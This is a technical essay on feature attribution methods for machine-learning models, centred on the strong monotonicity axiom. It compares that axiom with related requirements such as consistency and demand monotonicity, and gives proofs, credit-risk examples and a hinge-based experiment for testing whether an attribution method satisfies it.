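Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from the peer-to-peer site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from random-baseline Shapley, which averages baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from the data, than when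 it came from conditional Shapley. This is expected, because in a linear model a feature's random-baseline score is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, which is the change the experiment measures.

Their other experiment supports conditional Shapley. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley recovered more of the 40 than ranking by random-baseline Shapley. A biologist choosing genes for further tests cares about the disease, so would rather share the credit among correlated genes than follow the lasso's somewhat arbitrary selection.

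The biologist could also change the model. Chen and colleagues fitted an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, and found that those features then shared the credit, even with random-baseline Shapley. The choice of model then reflects the biologist's view of the data, while the attributions only describe that model.

An auditor may ask both questions. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Conditional Shapley still gave body mass index some credit, because it is correlated with features in the model. Conditional Shapley could likewise reveal that a lender's model depends on a protected feature indirectly, through features that act as substitutes for it, though Chen and colleagues note that an ordinary correlation analysis can also find such substitutes.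 Because conditional Shapley scores measure association as well as the model's response, strong monotonicity is a fair demand only on scores that someone presents as a description of the model. That includes conditional Shapley scores that a lender shows a regulator as evidence of what its model uses.

### Trained models rarely meet the condition

The condition on slopes must hold at every point, and two separately trained neural networks will rarely meet it because each is typically steeper than the other in some places. Strong monotonicity then doesn't constrain their scores, so it may seem irrelevant to readers who compare such models.

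Some updates do meet the condition by design. A developer may raise one coefficient, double all the predictions of a model whose output never falls as the feature increases, or add a term that never falls as the feature increases. More importantly, the axiom tests the method, much as a shop tests its scale with standard weights before using it to weigh apples. If a method gets the order wrong for two models whose slopes are easy to compare, readers have less reason to rely on it for networks too complex to compare at every input.

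Retraining causes a different problem, which the axiom cannot solve. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, studied models that differ only in the random seed used in training. When two features are strongly correlated, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, one model may rely mostly on the first and another mostly on the second. They surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 68 percent of them. They think SHAP describes each model correctly, so they do not blame it for the instability.

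Strong monotonicity can require this instability. Suppose one training run gives two correlated features the coefficients 0.5 and 0.1, and another run gives them 0.1 and 0.5. Each model is steeper in a different feature, so the scores from a method that satisfies the axiom must show the swap or a tie. An auditor who compares one old model with one new one may therefore mistake a difference in random seeds for the effect of a policy. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 training runs, which they estimate brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1 percent. With a linear method, the average of the signed scores is the score for the models' average prediction, so an auditor can apply strong monotonicity to the old and new averages if their slopes meet the condition.

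### Useless methods also pass

Strong monotonicity is at most a necessary condition for a trustworthy explanation. A method can satisfy it while ignoring the model, by giving every feature a constant score, such as 0, or by reporting each feature's own value, xᵢ, as its score. With the second method, an applicant with three inquiries gets a score of 3 for inquiries from every lender, even one whose model does not use them. These scores would look plausible in a report, since they differ between applicants and rise with the number of inquiries.

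We could require the score to rise when the slope is greater everywhere and the feature differs from its baseline value. That would exclude both methods, but a method that multiplied any suitable method's scores by 1,000 would still pass.

Requirements that reward stability have a similar weakness. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reliability index equal to 1/(1 + d), where d is the average change in an explanation after small disturbances. One form of the index uses the change in explanations between successive versions of a model. A method that always returns 0 gets the maximum index of 1, because its explanations never change. The index can also be high when strong monotonicity is violated. If a coefficient rises slightly and the feature's score drops from 0.90 to 0.89, the score has moved in the wrong direction, but the index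 stays high because the change is small.

### Impossibility theorems

Even if an attribution method satisfies the axiom, readers also cannot infer from a score how the model behaves near the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a strong negative result about such inferences. In its setup, a user sees a feature's attribution for one input and must decide between two hypotheses about the model near that input, for instance that raising the feature raises the output or that it lowers it. The user may apply any decision rule, including a random one.

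Let p be the lowest probability of a correct verdict over all models that fit one hypothesis, and q the lowest over all models that fit the other. For any method with completeness and linearity,

p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = 1/2 and reaches the same limit. The theorem assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models includes certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption. Linearity is weaker here than before. It requires only that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

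The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur with any score. For example, the functions x and 4x − 3x² both equal 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so a complete method must give x a score of 1 in both. But their slopes at the input are 1 and −2. An applicant who took the positive score to mean that increasing x would raise the output would be wrong about the second function.

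Strong monotonicity compares only models whose output never falls as the feature increases, but this removes only part of the difficulty. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, min(2x, 1) and max(0, 2x − 1) both meet this condition and both get a score of 1. Around the input, the first is flat and the second has slope 2. Neither function is steeper everywhere, so the axiom does not apply to the pair. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score as the change in output, which satisfies strong monotonicity, and the theorem still applies to it. A reader can use the axiom to infer the order of scores from the order of slopes, but cannot infer how the slopes compare from equal scores or a higher score.

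The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ten trained networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. For questions about local behaviour, the researchers suggest evaluating the model at many nearby points. An auditor who wants to know whether a model responds more steeply to age can measure the slopes this way instead of inferring them from attributions.

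Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley both satisfy completeness and linearity, so Caraker and colleagues are mistaken when they summarise the theorem as showing that the two properties cannot coexist. The theorem limits what users can infer from methods that have these properties.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025, revised November 2026) traces such failures to model complexity. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions at other points more than the original prediction alone does. By this standard, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative for simpler classes of models, such as functions with small slopes and curvature, or trees of limited depth.

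Limited curvature helps because it restricts how quickly a slope can change. Suppose an applicant's log-odds of default rise at a rate of 0.5 per inquiry, and this rate can change by at most 0.1 with each further inquiry. Then one more inquiry must add at least 0.45 to the log-odds. If the rate could change without limit, we could infer nothing from the current rate about the effect of the next inquiry. The result of Günther and colleagues therefore suggests giving auditors information about a model's smoothness along with its attributions.

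### What user studies have tested

Whether a falling score misleads people is an empirical question, and recent user studies provide some indirect evidence, mostly about other kinds of explanation. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) describes a study in which participants corrected an agent's moves in a simple grid game and then compared its old and new behaviour. They tended to assume that updates helped, and they judged updates more accurately when they saw both versions side by side in a situation where the two behaved very differently. The paper also cites earlier work in which changes in explanations between updates affected how accurate and consistent a system seemed. These findings support the premise that people compare versions, and suggest that they may accept a reassuring change too readily.

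*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that inconsistencies within a language model's explanation can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. But an audit report with one score per feature contains no such visible inconsistency. Readers who see only that the score for age went down have no reason to suspect that the slope went up.

Higher trust is not evidence of a better explanation either. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), 213 participants trusted a system more when it gave explanations, with no significant difference between pictures, rules and text. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people unsure whether they could solve a problem were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when a brief explanation came with it.

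Results also vary with the type of explanation and the setting. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) examined counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to differ for the prediction to change. Only those that gave ranges of values significantly increased reliance on the system, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies for trust, understanding and task performance.

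None of these studies tested strong monotonicity. A direct test would show people the attributions for two models, one of which responds more steeply to a given feature at every input, and ask which model relies on that feature more. Some participants would see scores from a method that satisfies the axiom, and others from a method that gives the steeper model the lower score.

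## Similar requirements that are often confused with it

Sundararajan and Najmi use "strong monotonicity" for two requirements in the same paper. In one appendix it means their own axiom about partial derivatives, and in the next it means Young's condition on games. They equate Young's condition with consistency, a requirement from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* by Lundberg and Lee (2017). *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives consistency the heading "Consistency / Monotonicity". Other authors use "monotonicity" for requirements that involve only one model. The table distinguishes these requirements by what stays the same and what changes in each comparison.

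| Requirement | Stays the same | Changes | Condition | Requirement on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | Input, baseline, feature | Model | The new model is at least as steep in the feature at every point, and the old one never responds negatively | The magnitude does not fall |
| Consistency | Input, baseline, feature | Model | The feature adds at least as much to every combination of present features | The signed score does not fall |
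| Demand monotonicity | Model, baseline, values of the other features | The feature's value | The output never falls as the feature rises | Raising the value does not lower the score |
| Individual monotonicity | Model, input, baseline, feature | Nothing | The output never falls as the feature rises, and the feature is above its baseline value | The score is at least 0 |
| Pairwise monotonicity | Model, input, baseline | Feature | Raising one feature increases the output at least as much as raising the other by the same amount | The more important feature's score per unit is at least as large |

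### Consistency

Lundberg and Lee treat each feature as either present or absent. An absent feature can take its baseline value, or the method can average the model's output over the values the feature might have. Let v(S) be the resulting output when only the features in S are present. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, states consistency for two models as follows. If

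v₂(S ∪ {i}) − v₂(S) ≥ v₁(S ∪ {i}) − v₁(S) for every set S without feature i,

then aᵢ(f₂) ≥ aᵢ(f₁).

The scores here keep their signs, and the contributions may be negative. For example, Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, asked a language model which industry the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" describes. We can treat the probabilities of technology and finance as two models. Adding the word "AI" raised the probability of technology from 0.24 to 0.82 when the sentence did not contain "lending", and from 0.05 to 0.56 when it did. In the same two cases, it lowered the probability of finance from 0.16 to 0.03 and from 0.82 to 0.33. Since "AI" adds more to technology in both cases, consistency requires its score to be higher for technology, and baseline Shapley gives 0.55 for technology and −0.31 for finance. Strong monotonicity does not cover this comparison,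 because there is no partial derivative with respect to a word and "AI" lowers one of the outputs.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, report that the older Saabas method for decision trees fails consistency. The Saabas method follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. Suppose half of all applicants have an overdue account, half have a recent inquiry, and the two are independent. Tree A adds 0.8 to the log-odds of default only for applicants with both, and splits on overdue accounts first. For such an applicant, the average output rises from 0.2 to 0.4 at the first split and to 0.8 at the second, so the inquiry scores 0.4. Tree B gives the same outputs plus 0.1 for any inquiry, and splits on inquiries first. Its average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 0.9, so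 the inquiry scores only 0.25, although it adds more to the output in Tree B than in Tree A.

*Explainable AI for Trees* traces this failure to the method's use of a single order. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value does, gives the inquiry a score of 0.3 for tree A and 0.35 for tree B.

### From slopes to contributions

If absent features take their baseline values, the condition of strong monotonicity implies the condition of consistency for any feature above its baseline. To prove this, take two models with ∂f₂/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 everywhere, and let xᵢ > x'ᵢ. Choose any set S without feature i. Keep the other features at their values in the mixed case z(S), and move feature i from x'ᵢ to xᵢ. Write z(S, t) for the point on this path where feature i equals t. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the feature's contribution is

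f(z(S ∪ {i})) − f(z(S)) = ∫ ∂f/∂xᵢ( z(S, t) ) dt, with t running from x'ᵢ to xᵢ.

At every t, the slope of f₂ is at least that of f₁, which is at least zero. The integrals are therefore in the same order:

f₂(z(S ∪ {i})) − f₂(z(S)) ≥ f₁(z(S ∪ {i})) − f₁(z(S)) ≥ 0.

Since S could be any set without feature i, the condition of consistency holds, and a consistent method must give aᵢ(f₂) ≥ aᵢ(f₁). Strong monotonicity concerns magnitudes, so we also need aᵢ(f₁) ≥ 0. This follows if the method gives 0 to features that a model ignores. Feature i's contributions in f₁ are at least as large as in a model that ignores it, where they are all 0, so consistency requires aᵢ(f₁) ≥ 0.

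When a feature is below its baseline, the integral runs from a higher value to a lower one. The steeper model's contributions are then more negative, so consistency gives it the lower signed score, which has the larger magnitude. Therefore, any consistent method of this kind that gives a score of 0 to features the model ignores satisfies strong monotonicity on both sides of the baseline, provided the paths stay inside the domain.

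For example, suppose two credit models use n, the number of inquiries, and s, which runs from 0 for a long credit history to 1 for a short one. The first model is 0.3n and the second is 0.3n + 0.1ns, so their slopes in n are 0.3 and 0.3 + 0.1s. For an applicant with n = 3 and s = 1, compared with a baseline of zeros, inquiries add 0.9 to either model when s is held at 0. When s is 1, they add 0.9 to the first model and 1.2 to the second. Baseline Shapley averages the two contributions within each model, giving inquiries a score of 0.9 in the first and 1.05 in the second.

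The reverse implication fails because consistency applies to more pairs of models. In the earlier pair of trees, one adds 0.2 to the log-odds at three inquiries and the other adds 1.0 at five. For an applicant with six inquiries and a baseline of none, the contributions are 0.2 and 1.0, so consistency requires the second tree's score to be at least as large as the first's. The pair does not meet even the derivative-free condition of strong monotonicity.

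A method can therefore satisfy strong monotonicity and fail consistency. One example is a method that multiplies a feature's change from the baseline by the model's slope at the baseline. It satisfies strong monotonicity because a model that is at least as steep as another everywhere is also at least as steep at the baseline. But with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, it gives the feature a score of 2 for the model x and 0 for x², although the feature contributes 2 to the first model's output and 4 to the second's. This violates consistency, which requires the score for x² to be at least as high as the score for x. Integrated gradients also fails consistency, because it uses slopes between the baseline and the input, while consistency restricts only the outputs at the mixed cases.

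The proof does not work for conditional Shapley, whose contributions also depend on correlations in the data. It satisfies consistency when v(S) is the expected output given the known features, but still fails strong monotonicity. A lender who reads that SHAP is consistent needs to know how the software defines an absent feature before concluding that a feature gets a larger score when the model responds to it more steeply.

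### One feature in one model

Individual monotonicity concerns only the sign of a score. If the predicted risk never falls as overdue payments increase, an applicant with more overdue payments than the baseline must get a score of at least 0 for that feature. In *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, Dangxing Chen (2023) calls this requirement "average individual monotonicity" and uses "individual monotonicity" for the monotonicity of the model itself. Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients both satisfy the requirement.

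For linear methods, a requirement on the sign of a score also implies a comparison between models. Chen and Gao (2024), in *Attribution Methods in Asset Pricing*, use this to compare how sensitive two assets are to interest rates. Suppose the assets have prices f and g, and the slope of f in the interest rate xᵢ is at least that of g everywhere (∂f/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂g/∂xᵢ). An investor who buys the first asset and sells the second short holds a position worth f − g, which never falls as the rate rises. If the rate is above its baseline value, individual monotonicity requires its score for f − g to be at least 0. By linearity this score is aᵢ(f) − aᵢ(g), so aᵢ(f) ≥ aᵢ(g). The two prices may depend on different other features, so Chen and Gao also assume that removing a feature that a price does not depend on leaves the other scores unchanged.

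They call the result first-order monotonic dominance. For features above their baseline, it amounts to strong monotonicity with signed scores, without the condition that both slopes be at least zero. Chen and Guo reuse the name for a requirement about finite changes, which is closer to consistency.

Demand monotonicity compares two inputs. If the predicted risk never falls as inquiries rise, an applicant with three recent inquiries must get at least as high a score for inquiries as an otherwise identical applicant with two. Chen and Guo apply the same idea to words. In a sentence about a company's earnings, the word "strong" scored 0.95 for positive sentiment. When they replaced it with "stable", the new word scored 0.57.

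Conditional Shapley can violate demand monotonicity even for a linear model. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the model 100x + y when the only possible inputs are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1), all equally likely. If x is 1, raising y from 0 to 1 lowers y's score from about 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, so learning that y is 0 raises the expected output from 67.3 to 100, and y's score includes part of that increase.

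Neither demand monotonicity nor strong monotonicity implies the other. Dividing the whole change in output equally among the features satisfies demand monotonicity, because if raising a feature never lowers the output, it never lowers the total being divided. But this method violates strong monotonicity, as in the example of the two product managers. Integrated gradients satisfies strong monotonicity but does not always satisfy demand monotonicity. Chen and Gao prove that it does for features above their baseline if the model's slope in the feature is never negative and never falls as the feature rises. This result covers the stock price in the standard pricing formula for a call option, which is the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

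The equal split is also a counterexample to Chen's theorem that demand monotonicity implies individual monotonicity. The proof starts from an input equal to the baseline, where all scores are 0, and raises one feature, so it covers only inputs in which every other feature has its baseline value. For x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the output is 1 lower than at the baseline, so the equal split gives x₁ a score of −1/2, although raising x₁ always raises the output. The theorem holds if we add the rule that any feature at its baseline value scores 0, which Baseline Shapley follows.

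Chen also questions whether lenders always need demand monotonicity. To explain why a customer's risk has changed, a lender can use the customer's earlier record as the baseline. If overdue payments have increased since then, individual monotonicity is enough to guarantee that their score is not negative.

### Two features in one model

Chen illustrates pairwise monotonicity with a credit model that counts payments more than two months overdue separately from those between one and two months overdue. A longer delay is more serious, so adding a payment to the first count should raise the predicted risk at least as much as adding it to the second. If this holds whatever the counts are, the model has "strong pairwise monotonicity". "Strong" here distinguishes it from a weaker property that applies only when the two features have equal values. For example, a graduate science programme might prefer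 an extra point in mathematics to one in verbal reasoning when an applicant's two scores are equal, but not when the verbal score is far too low.

Chen requires the attributions to respect this order per unit. If the model has strong pairwise monotonicity and both counts are above their baseline values, the score per longer delay must be at least the score per shorter delay. Integrated gradients satisfies this requirement, but baseline Shapley does not. Chen's counterexample is

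f = ln(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂),

where x₁ counts the longer delays and x₂ the shorter ones. The applicant has four longer delays and one shorter one, and the baseline has none.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Per longer delay | Score for x₂ | Per shorter delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.66 | 0.67 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.19 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The curve flattens as delays accumulate. Baseline Shapley adds all four longer delays at once, so their average always includes a flatter part of the curve. The single shorter delay comes first in half the orders, where it gets credit for the steepest part. Integrated gradients compares the two slopes at the same points, where their ratio is always 10 to 9.

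Chen worries that the baseline Shapley scores could make a customer think that longer delays matter less. Both methods give the longer delays the higher total, so the customer would think this only after dividing each score by the number of payments. Chen's later work compares total scores. *Explaining Risks* requires one feature's total score to be at least as high as another's if adding the first feature to any combination of the remaining features gives at least as high an output as adding the second. Baseline Shapley satisfies this requirement. Chen and Guo prove that it also satisfies a similar requirement for words, individual monotonicity, demand monotonicity and their own requirement comparing one feature across two models. They find that it fails symmetric monotonicity, which changes both the model and the feature.

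The per-unit result can be used to detect models that lack strong pairwise monotonicity. Chen trained a small neural network on public credit data and examined a borrower with three payments at least 90 days overdue, one 60 to 89 days overdue and one 30 to 59 days overdue. Integrated gradients gave a lower score per payment to the longest delays than to those of 60 to 89 days. It never does this in a model with strong pairwise monotonicity, so the network must lack that property. Baseline Shapley showed a similar pattern, but it can do so even when the model is strongly pairwise monotonic. Chen confirmed this with a second model built to have the property, where baseline Shapley still gave the longest delays the lower score per payment for one borrower.

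Neither method was as useful for finding a different flaw. When Chen added another payment 30 to 59 days overdue, the network's predicted probability of default fell by 0.015. Comparing the two predictions revealed this flaw immediately, but the baseline Shapley score for these payments rose anyway. The integrated gradients score fell, but it can fall in the same way when the model is sound, because integrated gradients does not satisfy demand monotonicity.

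Lenders may also add up the scores of related features. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, show that this sum can fall when a borrower's record gets worse. Their model predicts a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s = −10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃, x₁ counts shorter delays, x₂ counts longer ones, and x₃ is a feature that lowers the risk. They compare a borrower with values (3, 3, 2) to one with a worse record, (0, 6, 2), whose delays are all long. With a baseline of zeros, the combined score for delays falls from 1.25 to 1.00 under baseline Shapley and from 1.80 to 1.50 under integrated gradients. The predicted probability is almost 1 for both borrowers, so completeness requires their scores to have almost the same total. Because x₃ offsets less of the risk in the worse record, its negative score is closer to zero, and the combined score for delays must be lower. They recommend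 treating the two counts as a single feature when computing Shapley values, which gives delays a score of about 1.00 for both borrowers.

### Monotonicity as a grade for explanations

Researchers who evaluate explanations experimentally use "monotonicity" in another sense. AI Explainability 360, a toolkit that IBM released in 2019, includes a monotonicity test that its developers credit to Ronny Luss and colleagues. The test starts from a baseline and switches the features to their input values in order of their attributions. An explanation passes if the probability of the predicted class never falls. In 2020, An-phi Nguyen and María Rodríguez Martínez proposed a different score under the same name. They rank the features once by the magnitude of their attributions and once by how uncertain the prediction becomes when each feature's value is unknown, then measure how well the two rankings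 agree.

Both grade the attributions for one model, whereas strong monotonicity compares attributions across two. The result of the IBM test can also depend more on the model than on the explanation. If the output never falls as any feature rises, and every feature is above its baseline, then every order passes, even a random one. If the model is x₁ − x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), no order passes, not even the one given by the model's natural scores, 1 and −1, because switching x₂ from 0 to 1 always lowers the output.

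The order in which features are switched matters when they interact. For x₂(2x₁ − 1), with the same input and baseline, switching x₁ first keeps the output at 0 and then raises it to 1, which passes, but switching x₂ first lowers the output from 0 to −1 before it rises to 1, which fails.

Scoring well on Nguyen and Martínez's metric does not imply strong monotonicity either, because the metric uses only rankings. Dividing all of a model's attributions by their sum leaves the ranking of their magnitudes unchanged. But each attribution becomes a share of the total, and that share can fall even when the model becomes steeper in that feature.

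## How to check a method, by proof and by experiment

An experiment can show that a method violates strong monotonicity, but showing that a method satisfies it usually requires a proof. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, ask for formal requirements on explanations that researchers can test or even prove, and strong monotonicity allows both. For linear methods, the proof consists of checking the signs of a set of weights, and researchers can use the same weights to choose which experiments to run.

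### Only the feature's own slope may matter

If two models have the same non-negative slope ∂f/∂xᵢ everywhere, strong monotonicity applies in both directions, so feature i's score must have the same magnitude in both. If the feature can take every value in an interval, two such models differ only by a function of the other features. A method therefore fails if adding such a function to a model that never decreases in feature i changes the magnitude of that feature's score.

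Another quick check is to rewrite a program without changing the function it computes. Both versions have the same slopes, so if the function never falls as the feature rises, the feature's score must have the same magnitude in both. A method that adds up the absolute values of a feature's coefficients fails this check, because it gives x a score of 1 when the function is written as x and a score of 5 when it is written as 3x − 2x. In a ReLU network, we can double all the weights into a hidden unit, including its constant term, and halve the weights out of it. The function stays the same because ReLU(2s)/2 = ReLU(s). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list this requirement as a separate axiom, implementation invariance, which also covers functions that decrease and requires the scores to have the same sign.

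A linear method must give every feature a score of 0 in the model that always outputs 0. A model that does not depend on feature i has the same zero slope in that feature, so a linear method that satisfies strong monotonicity must give feature i a score of 0 there too. If two models have the same slope in feature i, their difference does not depend on that feature, so the method must give feature i the same signed score in both, even if the slope is sometimes negative.

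### The weight test

We can therefore write a linear method's score as a weighted integral of the feature's slope:

aᵢ(f) = ∫ w(z) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(z) dz

Here z runs over the domain, and w(z) is the weight the method gives to the slope at z. The weights depend on the method, the input and the baseline, but not on the model. If all the weight lies on a line, the integral becomes an integral along that line, and if it lies at a few points, the integral becomes a sum.

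The test is this: *the method satisfies strong monotonicity exactly when, for each feature, input and baseline, the weights never take both signs.*

To prove that such a method passes, take two models with ∂f₂/∂xᵢ ≥ ∂f₁/∂xᵢ ≥ 0 everywhere. If no weight is negative, multiplying the slopes by w(z) and integrating preserves their order, so aᵢ(f₂) ≥ aᵢ(f₁) ≥ 0. If no weight is positive, the same argument with −w gives aᵢ(f₂) ≤ aᵢ(f₁) ≤ 0, so the score for f₂ is again at least as large in magnitude.

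To prove the converse, suppose the weights are positive in one region and negative in another. Choose a continuous function p(z) that is positive somewhere in the positive region and zero outside it, and a similar function n(z) for the negative region. Each is the slope of some model. To build a model with slope p, hold the other features fixed and integrate p along feature i, starting from the feature's lowest value. Call this model f₁, and build a model g with slope n in the same way. The score for f₁ is some positive number A, and the score for g is some negative number −B. Now add a little of g to f₁:

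f₂ = f₁ + εg,  so  aᵢ(f₂) = A − εB.

The slope of f₂ is p + εn, which is at least p everywhere, and p is never negative. But for any ε between 0 and A/B, the score for f₂ lies between 0 and A. The score has shrunk even though the model has become steeper, so the method fails strong monotonicity.

Assuming that the weights exist adds little. If a linear method satisfies the axiom for all models with continuous slopes on a closed, bounded box, the same argument shows that it can't give some non-negative slopes positive scores and others negative ones. By a theorem of Frigyes Riesz, it then has weights of a single sign. But the converse needs a rich class of models. If every model were linear, each slope would be constant and only the total weight would matter, so a method with weights of both signs could still satisfy the axiom.

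Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's definition of a *path method* shows how to read off the weights. The method follows a path γ(t) from the baseline at t = 0 to the input at t = 1, and gives feature i the score

aᵢ(f) = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

A path method weights each slope by γᵢ′(t), the rate at which the feature changes along the path. If the path never reverses direction in a feature, these weights all have the same sign and the method passes. Integrated gradients passes because its path is a straight line. Averaging several such paths between the same baseline and input preserves the sign.

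A path that doubles back can fail. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), and let the path run from the baseline to (2, 0), then up to (2, 1), then back to the input. The score for x₁ is

f(2, 0) − f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) − f(2, 1).

The weights are positive on the way out, where x₂ = 0, and negative on the way back, where x₂ = 1. The model x₁ gets a score of 2 − 1 = 1. The model x₁ + ½x₁x₂ is at least as steep in x₁ wherever x₂ is not negative, but it gets a score of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. This method is linear, satisfies completeness and gives ignored features a score of 0, so those three properties together do not guarantee strong monotonicity.

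Weights can also have both signs when a method averages over baselines above and below the input. Baselines below the input give positive weights and those above it give negative weights, and the two sets apply to different parts of the feature's range.

### The hinge experiment

An experimenter can exploit the same weakness without knowing the weights, by making the model respond more steeply to a feature over part of its range. The hinge function ReLU(xᵢ − k) is convenient for this because it is flat below the threshold k and has slope 1 above it.

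1. Secure a model f₁ whose output never falls as feature i rises, and compute the feature's score for one input.
2. Choose a threshold k and a small positive number c, and let f₂ = f₁ + c·ReLU(xᵢ − k). Add the hinge to the finished model, because retraining could change the slopes elsewhere.
3. Recompute the score with the same input, baseline, background data and random draws.
4. Flag any fall in magnitude that is larger than the numerical error.
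5. Repeat with other thresholds, inputs and values of c, and with the hinge multiplied by non-negative functions of the other features.

Suppose a single feature x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, and a method scores x by subtracting the model's average output from its output at the given input. The input is x = 2, and the starting model is √x, which increases with x.

| x | √x | √x + 0.05·ReLU(x − 2) |
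|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 (the input) | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| 3 | 1.732 | 1.782 |
| Average output | 1.382 | 1.399 |
| Score | 0.032 | 0.015 |

The hinge makes the model steeper above 2 and leaves it unchanged below, yet the score falls by half. The output at the input stays the same, but the output at 3 rises, which raises the average. This is a one-feature version of Sundararajan and Najmi's comparison between √x + y and x + y. They also explain that the score falls because the change has a larger effect on the background points.

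We can rewrite the score to find its weights:

f(2) − (f(1) + f(2) + f(3))/3 = ⅓(f(2) − f(1)) − ⅓(f(3) − f(2)).

The slope has a weight of 1/3 between 1 and 2, and −1/3 between 2 and 3. The method fails the weight test because the second weight is negative, and the hinge at 2 adds slope in that interval.

Adding a straight line to the model would not reveal the failure. Adding 0.05x raises both the output at the input and the average output by 0.10, because the input equals the average value of x. The line adds the same slope everywhere, so the positive and negative weights cancel. Doubling the model's output would not reveal the failure either, because any linear method then doubles the score.

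| Model | Score for x |
|---|---|
| √x | 0.032 |
| √x + 0.05x | 0.032 |
| 2√x | 0.064 |
| √x + 0.05·ReLU(x − 2) | 0.015 |
| √x + 0.3·ReLU(x − 2) | −0.068 |

The last row shows why c should be small. A large hinge pushes the score so far past zero that its magnitude ends up higher than before. In this example, the magnitude falls only if c is below about 0.19.

The starting model also matters. For x², the method gives a score of 4 − 14/3, or about −0.67. Every hinge that changes this score makes it more negative, so its magnitude never falls and the experiment detects no violation.

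With a linear method, we can avoid both problems by scoring each hinge separately. The score for ReLU(x − k) is the total weight above k. Here it is 0 for k = 1, −1/3 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 3. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the weight in each interval, 1/3 between 1 and 2 and −1/3 between 2 and 3. Since this method's weights can change only at the three data values, these three hinges are enough to show whether it passes or fails. For most methods, a finite set of hinges can reveal a failure but can't rule one out.

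Step 5 multiplies the hinge by functions of the other features because some failures appear only when features interact. If a model depends on x₁ alone, the path that doubles back gives x₁ the score f(1) − f(0), since the outward and return trips between 1 and 2 cancel. The method therefore passes any test that uses a hinge in x₁ alone. Multiplying the hinge by x₂ makes it zero on the outward trip, where x₂ = 0, but keeps it active on the return. Adding 0.5·x₂·ReLU(x₁ − 1) to the model x₁ lowers x₁'s score from 1 to 0.5.

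A plain hinge can be added to a ReLU network as one extra hidden unit. A hinge multiplied by another feature usually can't, but a unit such as ReLU(xᵢ + b·xⱼ − k) serves a similar purpose. For any b, it never falls as xᵢ rises, and its threshold in xᵢ shifts with xⱼ. For decision trees, we can add c to the output whenever xᵢ ≥ k and apply the derivative-free version of the axiom.

### Errors from approximation

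Software often approximates the scores, and an approximation can break an axiom that the exact method satisfies. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) calls this the greatest unresolved issue in applications of the Shapley value, because researchers justify the method by its axioms and then compute an approximation instead. How badly an approximation violates strong monotonicity, if at all, depends on how the software computes it. The simplest check is to treat the approximation as a separate method and examine its weights.

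When software approximates integrated gradients with m points on the line, each slope gets the weight (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)/m, so the weights all have the same sign. If both models use the same points, the approximate scores are in the right order for every m, even when m is too small for the scores to be accurate. This guarantee does not extend to some high-order integration rules, which have negative weights.

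If the two models are evaluated at different points, the order of their scores can reverse. This can happen with the models x² and 1.02x² when the baseline is 0, the input is 1, and the slope is evaluated at the end of each step. The first model scores 1.050 with 20 steps, while the steeper model scores 1.023 with 300. With 20 steps for both, the scores are 1.050 and 1.071, which are about 5 percent too high but in the right order.

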